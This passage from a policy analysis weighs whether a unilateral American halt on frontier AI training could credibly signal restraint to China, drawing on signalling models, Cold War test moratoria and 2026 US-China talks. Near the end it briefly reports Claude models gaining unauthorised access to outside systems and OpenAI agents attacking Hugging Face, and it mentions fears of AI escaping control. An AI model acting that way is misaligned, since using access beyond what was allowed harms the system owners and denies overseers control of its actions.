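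This reverses Kydd's condition. The pretending state will accept a larger sunk cost than the sincere state will, so any sunk cost large enough to deter the pretender also deters the sincere state. Patell and Guest prove that neither sunk costs nor installment costs can separate the two in their model.

A state that ties its hands can still make a credible promise without revealing whether it is aggressive. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of at least 10, even an aggressive America does better by keeping it. The rival only needs to know that the penalty is large enough, not what America's motives are. The promise can reveal the state's type in one unusual case, where an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once.

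Reducible costs have to be just as large. America could put assets worth at least 10 in escrow with a third party and lose them if it attacked. Patell and Guest suggest housing large numbers of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. They concede that a politically acceptable deposit might be too small, and that an aggressive America might take the chips back. They also think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today.

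A penalty large enough to keep a government from breaking its pause can fail if that government's ambitions later grow. If the rival would lose 30 by being overpowered and 3 by going to war, it holds back only while it thinks there is at most a 3/30, or 10%, chance that a restrained America will turn aggressive. Above that, it attacks despite the signal.

### From using AI to building it

A halt in training avoids part of the power-shift problem because, while it lasts, the leader doesn't gain the new power that would make today's penalties look trivial. That makes a moratorium close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the harmful act difficult or impossible. But it is a weak guarantee, because the companies still have their models, staff and chips. If the government changed its mind, training could resume, and the problem would return as the models improved.

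A pause is fully subject to the type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change after it has signaled them. A two-year pause that began now would run past the November 2028 U.S. presidential election, and no president can bind a successor's intentions. Patell and Guest recommend continuing diplomacy for this reason, since each new exchange gives the rival more recent evidence of those intentions than the original promise did.

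Their result on sunk costs also applies if the pause is short and easy to reverse. An exploitative leader might gladly give up six months of revenue if that persuaded its rival to stop, and then restart first. Because the lost revenue would hurt a restrained leader just as much, such a pause might impress observers in Beijing but would give them little reason to conclude that America has no wish to dominate.

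A shrinking lead is better evidence of restraint than a financial loss. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of dominance if it keeps going, and a pause that used up most of its lead would cut this to 10%. An exploitative leader that values dominance at 10 would lose 4 by pausing, while a restrained leader that values it at only 2 would lose 0.8. If either would gain 2 from being believed, only the restrained leader would pause. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the kind of loss matters more than its size in dollars.

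This creates an awkward choice for supporters of a moratorium. Critics object most to the lost lead, but that loss is also what a state feigning restraint would find hardest to bear, so a design that protected the lead would make the pause safer but less convincing. If the rival responded quickly, the leader would have lost little and could restart from nearly the same position, so the rival might wonder whether it had been fooled.

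A moratorium also has a harder task, because its supporters want the rival to give up its own frontier training. Patell and Guest want to dissuade the rival from starting a war, which it would prefer to avoid anyway. They point out that the rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, so modest reassurance could be enough. But a rival could be reassured enough not to attack American data centres and still see no reason to stop its own frontier training.

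### MIRI's case for stopping at home first

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the most direct argument for a domestic halt as a signal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They want a global halt lasting years or decades. Because international agreement is difficult, they suggest that the United States might halt first and use its existing lead to negotiate with everyone else. They argue that this would gain time and be a "clear and costly signal" that the US government takes the risks seriously.

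Barnett and Scher don't expect a national halt to last on its own, because other countries would eventually build more capable systems, which might escape human control or threaten American sovereignty. A domestic pause could be enough in the short term if the American lead is large, but China would have to take part from the start if the lead is small or nonexistent. They leave the size of the lead as a research question. They also consider a simultaneous pause, or one in which America makes other countries stop first.

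In Kydd's model, a restrained state wants to show that it won't exploit its rival. Barnett and Scher instead want America to show that it believes the technology is dangerous. A pause could show that belief without showing that a state won't exploit its rival, because even a government that wanted to dominate the world might stop if it thought its own AI would escape control.

A pause may signal danger more easily than it signals restraint. American companies have the most capable models and see their faults first, so a costly decision to stop would give Chinese officials some evidence that those models are dangerous, even if they distrusted American motives. That evidence could also change what China wants. In Gan's example, a rival that became worried enough about a country causing a catastrophe by racing alone would prefer to follow the leader's pause.

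But an exploitative government that thought AI was safe could fake this signal too, to frighten its rival into stopping. The rival would again have to judge whether the leader had lost more than it could expect to gain by faking. So the argument for a domestic halt is plausible, but Barnett and Scher only assert that the signal would help and don't work out when a rival would believe it.

### If the rival can't see the halt

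China could read an American moratorium law, but it couldn't easily tell whether every laboratory was obeying it. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know about America's declared systems and be confident that it had no others. Showing that there are no secret data centres might require intrusive tracking of large amounts of compute inside the United States. A halt in new releases wouldn't be enough, because companies could keep training models without releasing them, as they could under the slowdown that *America First* proposes.

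The possibility of a secret programme makes a pause a weaker signal, but the pause can still be believable. With the payoffs in Kydd's model, a restrained rival should pause in the main round if it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to be restrained. Suppose the rival's initial estimate is 25%, a restrained leader would always halt, and an exploitative one would announce a halt and secretly keep training 40% of the time. On hearing the announcement, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4), or about 45%, which is still just below the threshold. If better monitoring meant that an exploitative leader would do this only 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 77%. Monitoring could therefore be far from perfect and still give the rival enough confidence to pause, although how much monitoring a pause needs is a separate problem.

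### If the rival sees another reason for it

CSET warns that governments can send costly signals by accident, that signals can be noisy, and that officials may misread them if they don't understand the technology. Private companies add to the confusion because they do much of the work and may see the costs differently from their government. For example, OpenAI paused in September 2026 to make repairs, and American states are restricting data centres because of local complaints. Neither decision is much evidence of whether Washington would exploit a Chinese pause.

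A national moratorium could meet the same suspicion. If Chinese officials thought that angry voters or a serious accident would have forced any American government to stop, they would learn little about the current government's intentions. Suppose that under such pressure a restrained leader would always halt and an exploitative leader would halt 80% of the time. A rival that initially saw a 25% chance that the leader was restrained should raise that estimate to only about 29% after a halt.

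A halt prompted by an accident would say little about American goodwill, but it might still be good evidence that AI is dangerous, which is the signal MIRI has in mind. If America stopped because its models had proved uncontrollable, China would have reason to worry about its own, unless it blamed careless American companies.

Domestic pressure can also make a pause harder to reverse. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. But voters who wanted the moratorium for their own safety would have reason to punish its repeal. Public support would therefore make the decision to pause less revealing, but the promise to continue it more believable.

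Contradictory messages could also make a pause less believable. CSET observes that signals sent together can reinforce or undermine one another, and that matching statements from government and industry leaders make a commitment more credible. If Washington announced a moratorium alongside tighter chip export controls, American supporters of the pause could see restraint while Chinese officials saw an attempt to hold China back. President Trump's talk of winning the AI race would not help. Washington could reduce the confusion by stating why it had stopped, what it would do next and which policies it was keeping for other reasons, though making these statements would not require it to sacrifice much.

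### If the pause looks cheap

Even if a rival believed that America had deliberately stopped training, it might think America had given up very little. American companies could keep selling existing models, use idle chips to serve more customers and have their researchers look for better training methods. They might even welcome time to repair systems they were having trouble controlling. In Kydd's terms, such a pause would be the trial with stakes of 0.2, in which a restrained state and an exploitative one would both pause.

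The most serious weakness in Barnett and Scher's proposal is that a large American lead, which they think could let a domestic pause work alone, also makes the pause less risky and so less convincing as a signal. A country that was a year ahead could stop for two months without much danger, so the stop would prove little. The sacrifice in a ten-month stop would be much harder to dismiss, but the stop would use up most of the time the country had counted on for negotiation.

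A country leading in AI may be able to pause in a way that gives up enough of its lead to be believed but still keeps it ahead. To design such a pause, Washington would need to know how long its lead was and how long Beijing thought it was. If Chinese officials overestimated the American lead, they might dismiss a pause as a gesture even if it had used up most of the real lead.

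## Have rivals answered unilateral restraint before?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union several times stopped or cut back weapons activities, mostly nuclear, without waiting for a treaty. Sometimes the other side followed within days, sometimes it did nothing for years, and once it secretly did the opposite. Weapons are an imperfect guide to AI, but these episodes are the best evidence available on whether real governments reciprocate restraint, which game theory can only assume.

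### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for doing this deliberately in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the arms race as a chain of unilateral steps, each of which alarmed the rival into taking the next, and he wanted one side to start running it backwards. He called the strategy GRIT, for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of his rules:

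- A state should take bigger risks only as its rival reciprocates.
- Its concessions should vary in kind and place, and include scientific, cultural and economic steps as well as military ones.
- The rival should not be able to predict a concession before the announcement.
- The state must sincerely want to reduce tension, because both allies and enemies will soon notice if it doesn't.
- It should announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a declared policy, and invite some kind of answer.
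- It should keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond or causes trouble elsewhere.

*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) explains that each step has to be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the country taking it. Osgood also advised against asking for a specific concession in return, because a suspicious rival would probably think any specific request excessive. If the rival acted aggressively, the country should respond firmly, but not so harshly as to end the experiment.

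A national AI moratorium would fit these rules poorly. It would make the largest concession first, and its supporters want a specific response, which is for the rival to stop frontier training too. Pacing is closer to what Osgood had in mind. A government could slow its developers a little, invite the rival to reciprocate, and slow them further if it did.

Small steps have the same weakness as a low-stakes trial in Kydd's model, because an exploitative state can also take them without risking much. Osgood hoped that a long enough series of steps would become impossible to dismiss. Bidgood, who has argued for reviving GRIT between the United States and Russia, cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the strategy ensures that a partner who behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones, when cheating gains more. Osgood seems to have seen the problem,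 since in 1980 he published a longer list of ten criteria that put much more emphasis on protecting the initiating state if its rival defects.

Psychologists have tested how people respond to conciliation in laboratory games. In Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 people played against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the middle rounds, the opponent continued this erratic behaviour with some participants, while with others it announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. It cooperated with everybody in the last rounds. Some participants chose before the opponent, some after and some at the same time, which changed how exposed each side was. Such experiments have generally found that people cooperate more with an opponent who announces conciliatory moves and carries them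 out.

In another laboratory game, the opponent first answered people's penalties with penalties, then later made honest promises to cooperate. People whose penalties it had matched exactly cooperated more at first, but the effect faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when they exploited its promises. That fits Osgood's advice to keep responding to bad behaviour. However, these players had little at stake, and each faced a single opponent following a script. A government has to judge a rival whose leaders or policies may change.

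### Seven attempts

The table shows what one side gave up in seven cases, how well its rival could check, and what the rival did.

| Case | What one side gave up | What the rival could check | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Soviet nuclear tests, if the US and Britain stopped too | Large explosions, but not small underground ones | A US pause after seven months; Soviet tests resumed in September 1961 |
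| Kennedy's pledge, June 1963 | US tests in the atmosphere | Any test in the atmosphere | A Soviet pause without an announcement, and a treaty in under two months |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | US biological weapons | The destruction of stockpiles, but not all laboratory work | A treaty in 1972, and a secret Soviet programme |
| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | All Soviet nuclear tests | Large explosions, but not small underground ones | More than 20 US tests; joint verification work in 1988 |
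| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and thousands of tanks | The departure of whole divisions | No immediate cut; a treaty on conventional forces in 1990 |
| Bush's nuclear initiative, September 1991 | Most deployed US tactical nuclear weapons | Some withdrawals, without agreed inspections | Similar Soviet cuts eight days later |
| US test moratorium, 1992 | All US nuclear tests | Most underground explosions | Chinese tests until July 1996 and six French ones in 1995–96, then a treaty |

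### Who has just finished testing?

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. McDonnell (2023) points out in *Working with the Adversary* that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower was furious. He went ahead with the American series and enlarged it, so that his scientists would have plenty of data if he later decided to stop. In August he announced a pause from 31 October. Both countries then hurried through more tests. The Soviets carried out two in the first three days of November, after the pause should have begun, but Eisenhower overlooked them.

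The pause lasted nearly three years, although the two governments never agreed on how to check it. In the summer of 1958, scientists had thought that a network of monitoring stations could detect underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons. The last American tests before the pause suggested that the real threshold was closer to 20. Washington therefore asked for many more inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying.

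US intelligence judged in April 1961 that the Soviets had probably not cheated on the nuclear test moratorium, because exposure would do them too much political damage. But the fear of cheating still weakened the moratorium. Robert Komer, a White House aide, argued in May that the best military reason to resume testing was the growing risk that the Soviets would test in secret. By the summer, each government was mainly trying to make sure the other got the blame for ending the moratorium.

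The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later, so its engineers had almost certainly prepared during the moratorium. The United States followed two weeks later with a hurried series of tests that taught it little. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The moratorium had delayed testing but had not made either side less willing to test.

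Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in 1985. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August, initially until the end of the year, and repeatedly extended the moratorium even though the United States kept testing. He was unusually persistent by Osgood's standard, giving up only after 19 months, following an American test in February 1987.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, give several reasons for the American refusal. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop America from catching up. Some of his officials also thought Moscow wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, and Soviet documents from 1986 suggest they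 were at least partly right. Others remembered how the previous moratorium had ended and were determined "never to be taken in again".

Gorbachev's announcement of the 1985 moratorium itself caused trouble. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* describes reciprocity as an exchange in which one side manages impressions and the other processes information, and both governments made a poor impression. Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan only a day before going public, so American officials took the offer for propaganda. They hurriedly invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction.

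The invitation eventually led to cooperation. The two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988, measured explosions together later that year and in 1990 ratified two older treaties limiting the size of tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. This was a real benefit, but it came slowly. A country that stopped training AI models and had to wait three years for a joint verification experiment would probably consider the pause a failure.

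### Kennedy's speech

Admirers of GRIT most often cite President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records his promise that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The two governments agreed on an emergency hotline within ten days. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. Negotiators finished it on 25 July, after ten days of talks. Khrushchev told the American delegate that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

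Other steps followed over the next months. Bunn describes informal, unverified cuts by both countries in nuclear material production and military spending, along with small troop withdrawals in Central Europe. By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought it had almost worked too well. The Soviets had begun to make their own offers, and the US government worried that it would have to keep answering them, with West Germany objecting and an election approaching.

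It is hard to say how much of this the pledge caused. Khrushchev had already written to Kennedy in December 1962 that it was time "to put an end once and for all to nuclear tests", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). He had also accepted a proposal for high-level talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the speech. Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so both the pledge and the unannounced Soviet "answer" continued an existing lull.

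It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes Kennedy as familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found a copy listed in Kennedy's papers, but a man in Ann Arbor had sent it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until decades later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

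The speech may still have influenced the form of the deal. In 1959 and 1961 Khrushchev had rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere, and he accepted one about three weeks after Kennedy spoke. But the Cuban missile crisis and two years of heavy testing had come in between, and either could explain the change. The treaty also did little to constrain either military. Kennedy won the support of his Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

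### Cuts that both sides wanted

Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. This was one of the easiest concessions to check, because Western governments could watch the divisions leave. They did not cut their own forces straight away, but in May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed equal limits of about 275,000 on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a wider treaty in November 1990. Gorbachev had a struggling economy and far more tanks than NATO, so he had reasons to make cuts whatever the West did.

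The quickest exchange came in 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October, and Russia continued them after the Soviet Union broke up. Bunn calls the resulting cuts the fastest nuclear reductions ever. No inspectors checked them, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges.

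Bush's speech came a month after a failed coup in Moscow. Thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered across a disintegrating country, and both governments worried about who would end up with them. Bush's initiative made it politically easier for Gorbachev to collect them. This is good evidence that a unilateral step can be much faster than a treaty when both sides already want the same thing, but it only weakly supports the idea that such a step can persuade a reluctant rival.

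### Rivals that cheated or carried on

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The Soviet Union had been insisting that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but it dropped that demand in 1971. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has no inspection system. At the time, unilateral restraint appeared to have succeeded.

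Soon afterwards the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which became the largest in the world. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were just hiding their work better.

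The American renunciation of biological weapons is the most worrying precedent for an AI moratorium. The concession was large, real and partly visible, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that copied it. But small laboratories are easy to hide, and Soviet officials found it easier to believe that the Americans were lying than that they had given up the weapons. Nixon's government had also concluded that biological weapons had little military value, but that judgement did not dissuade the Soviets from pursuing them. This is a reason to doubt that an American pause would convince China that frontier AI is too dangerous to build.

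The American nuclear test moratorium of 1992 shows that a rival that is behind may openly keep testing. Congress imposed the moratorium in October, when Russia and France had already paused their own tests, and President Clinton extended it. China nevertheless carried out seven more tests, which most analysts think it used to finish designing smaller and more modern warheads. It announced its own moratorium in July 1996, on the day of its last test. France resumed testing in September 1995 and stopped after six explosions. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996.

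China did eventually stop testing nuclear weapons, and the other powers' restraint probably made it harder to continue. But it stopped about four years after the Americans, once it had what it needed from its tests. Rivals have left a newer American pledge unanswered for longer. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to carry out missile tests that destroy satellites. Bunn reports that scores of countries had joined by 2023, but not Russia or China.

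### Did the gesture make the difference?

In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), Horowitz objected that the strategy assumed what it needed to prove, that the other side was willing and able to follow. He thought the Cold War rested on national interests, which goodwill would not dissolve. The Belfer Center's article offers the best answer: in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted to avoid nuclear war and spend less on weapons, but each was too suspicious to act. A gesture could reduce that suspicion without having to create a shared interest.

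The cases mostly support that narrower claim. Rivals responded quickly when they had little left to gain by continuing, as in 1963 and 1991. Eisenhower agreed to stop testing in 1958 only after completing his planned tests. Reagan in 1985 and China in 1992 thought they still needed to test, so they kept testing. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states to act when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation, to make the step costly and hard to reverse, and to discuss it privately before announcing it.

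The advice about timing is a problem for an American AI moratorium. Chinese officials could repeat Reagan's complaint almost word for word, saying that the Americans have finished their models and now want China to stop before it catches up. McDonnell also finds that rivals cooperate more readily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders are thinking in decades and when cheating is hard to hide. But a halt in AI training would affect who is ahead, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

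Three of the seven cases drew a fairly prompt answer, but it would be a mistake to use three-sevenths as the chance that China would follow in a break-even calculation. People who favour unilateral steps remember 1963 and 1991, and gestures that nobody answered are less likely to be named and studied. McDonnell guards against this by including failures, though he considers only attempts at cooperation that involved the United States. Bidgood and Revill admit that three American and Soviet examples are too few to generalise from.

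Leaders also choose when to make concessions. If they mostly do so when they expect a good response, the historical record will overstate how well restraint would work at a bad time. But governments often act alone when relations are too poor for negotiation, which biases the record in the other direction. Conclusions also depend on the date of the assessment. Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium looked like a failure in 1987 but a partial success in 1990, and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons looked like a success until the Soviet programme came to light.

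### What the restrained side kept

The Soviet biological programme was an enormous betrayal, but the United States lost little security because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. In every case in the table, the leader kept enough military capability that his country would remain secure even if he had misjudged the rival. Kennedy kept testing nuclear weapons underground, Gorbachev kept the largest army in Europe, and Bush kept the missiles and submarines that deterred an attack.

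Critics of a unilateral AI pause accept nuclear cuts that leave a working deterrent, but argue that a country that stopped frontier training might not have that protection. They compare giving up a lead in AI to NATO destroying its entire arsenal while Russia and China kept theirs. If the rival kept going, the leader would lose its margin for error and might have to rush later, when the models were more dangerous and the extra months would have been worth more.

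Supporters can reply that a pause need not use up the whole lead. If a rival needed nine months to catch up, a leader that paused for three would still be about six months ahead. It would also keep its existing models, chips and researchers and, if it were the United States, its nuclear weapons. A partial or short pause is more like Kennedy's pledge than disarmament.

That reply is sound for a short pause, but a lead in AI erodes faster than a nuclear deterrent. A country needs only enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, so it can stop building them for years without becoming defenceless, even if its rival builds more. The value of an AI lead depends on how far behind the rival is, so it shrinks every month that the rival advances and the leader doesn't. Gorbachev could wait 19 months for an answer to his test moratorium, but a country with a nine-month lead in AI could not wait that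 long without losing it.

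## Would China answer an American pause?

If the American government stopped frontier training, it would need China to respond within months. Nobody knows whether China would, because the United States has never paused. The closest evidence comes from September 2026, when Chinese officials and state media attacked Dario Amodei's call for pacing within two days of its publication, but by the end of the month Beijing had agreed to regular talks with Washington about AI risks. These reactions can be reconciled because Amodei's plan would have kept China behind, while the talks required almost no concessions from it.

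### A "Cold War playbook"

The day after Amodei published his essay, the editors of the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

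Most of the anger was about the measures Amodei attached to the slowdown. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping the American lead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned how Beijing should interpret a request to cooperate on safety from a country restricting China's access to compute, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

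The timing was also bad. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

Chinese commentators mostly attribute the call for a slowdown to self-interest. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), another Global Times article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down. He predicts, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge. Both men see Amodei's call for a slowdown and Scott Bessent's refusal to pause as versions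 of the same policy of containing China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

### Would a government's pause get a better reception?

This is weak evidence of how China would respond to a moratorium. Amodei runs one company and can't stop anyone else's training, and he was asking China to accept a disadvantage with no end date. If Washington ordered a halt, the United States would have given something up before asking China for anything. The Global Times also chose which experts to quote.

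The chip controls do not explain all of the suspicion. In June Anthropic suggested a verified pause that laboratories in several countries would enter together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) doesn't list chip controls among the terms, but it still criticizes the idea. It notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before making the suggestion, that a pause would make it harder for new companies to compete, and that Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping America's National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. Much of this criticism came from Americans, including Trump's adviser David Sacks. The paper's broadest conclusion is that "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". If that is true, it rules out an American pause as well as a Chinese one in response.

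Some of these objections would lose their force if the American government stopped its own companies, and others would not.

| Chinese objection | Who raised it | Would it apply to a halt ordered by Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan tightens chip controls | Xiang Ligang, Global Times editors | Only if Washington kept tightening them |
| It locks in the American lead | Xin Qiang | Hardly, because the lead would shrink |
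| Anthropic wants to hold back competitors | Xiao Qian, Fudan University | Less, because Anthropic would have to stop too |
| American companies would carry on regardless | Ma Jihua | Yes, until China could check |
| Nobody can verify a pause | Fudan University | Yes |

Verification is the hardest of these to answer. The Fudan researchers point out that companies can announce a slowdown and keep improving models internally. They also note that in May the Pentagon arranged for eight technology companies to put their AI on classified military networks. Those agreements cover the use of models, not their training, but Chinese intelligence would have trouble telling the difference from outside.

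### The talks that followed

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xi Jinping arrived in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

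Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, was much friendlier than the ministries had been. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes him saying that the two countries had held "the first AI Dialogue" and needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". "Brakes" suggests a slowdown more than anything Guo said, although Xie meant brakes that both countries would install together.

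Xie also drew a lesson from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He said that an open-weight Chinese model "came to the rescue", and that this proved openness doesn't create insecurity. Barnett and Scher argue that an American halt would warn other countries that AI is dangerous. Xie's reaction counts against this, because even an alarming accident led a senior Chinese diplomat to conclude that American AI was too closed. He may have been speaking for effect in an interview, and officials in Beijing may be more worried than he admits. But China could easily respond the same way to a halt after another American accident.

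The November round produced little. Bessent had said he expected the talks to cover testing models before release and keeping humans in command, but China's public summary didn't list those topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they should report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a writer EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

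In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The following day Bessent announced one concrete result, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account omits this agreement. None of these accounts mentions the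 separate AI Dialogue session that both governments had promised to hold by the end of the month.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the military agreement only modestly extends an older one. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Both agreements restrict how governments use AI without limiting what they can train.

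On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In September, Amodei had asked for a crackdown on such remote access. Washington had therefore adopted a part of his plan that Chinese commentators called containment, but not the slowdown. Anyone in Beijing who had read his essay as a "Cold War playbook" would have felt vindicated.

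The dialogue is still worth having, and a government that wanted to pause could use it to explain itself privately first. We can learn very little from it about reciprocity, because neither side has yet given anything up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why China might follow

Chinese leaders say they worry about losing control of AI. Xi has raised it at both autumn meetings, and ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for a faster effort to build a system for managing AI security risks. Chen's article criticises Amodei, but it also reports Anthropic's admission that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, and presents this as a sign that AI can exceed its developers' intended limits. Chinese state media are therefore telling readers that the danger is real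 while attacking the American remedy for it.

It is hard to judge how far this worry extends, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who talks about AI *anquan* may be thinking of foreign hackers or unwelcome political content. China would also have to be very worried to change its choice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower facing a leader with an advantage of 0.2 matches a pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Nothing Xi has said in public indicates whether he thinks a catastrophe would be anywhere near that bad.

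Fear of losing the race could also lead China to pause. In the same example, the follower wins only 12% of the time if both countries race, so it should welcome a truce. But a unilateral American halt would give China the benefits of a truce without requiring anything in return. Fear of losing would therefore lead China to stop only if it expected America to resume if it didn't.

China might also give up little by agreeing to a pause. A country some months behind could promise to do no frontier training and keep training weaker models until it caught up, so the promise would not constrain it during those months. Qi quotes analysts at JPMorgan saying that China competes on "cost, openness and distribution", a strategy that depends less on having the very best model. But such a promise would do little to reassure Washington, because it would not test China's restraint until Chinese laboratories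 had caught up.

### Why it might carry on

An American halt would give China a chance to overtake, and some in China would think the chance was a good one. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bessent, however, thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. Beijing's decision would depend on how far behind its leaders believe China is, whether or not they are right. The smaller they think the gap is, the more an American halt would look to them like an opening.

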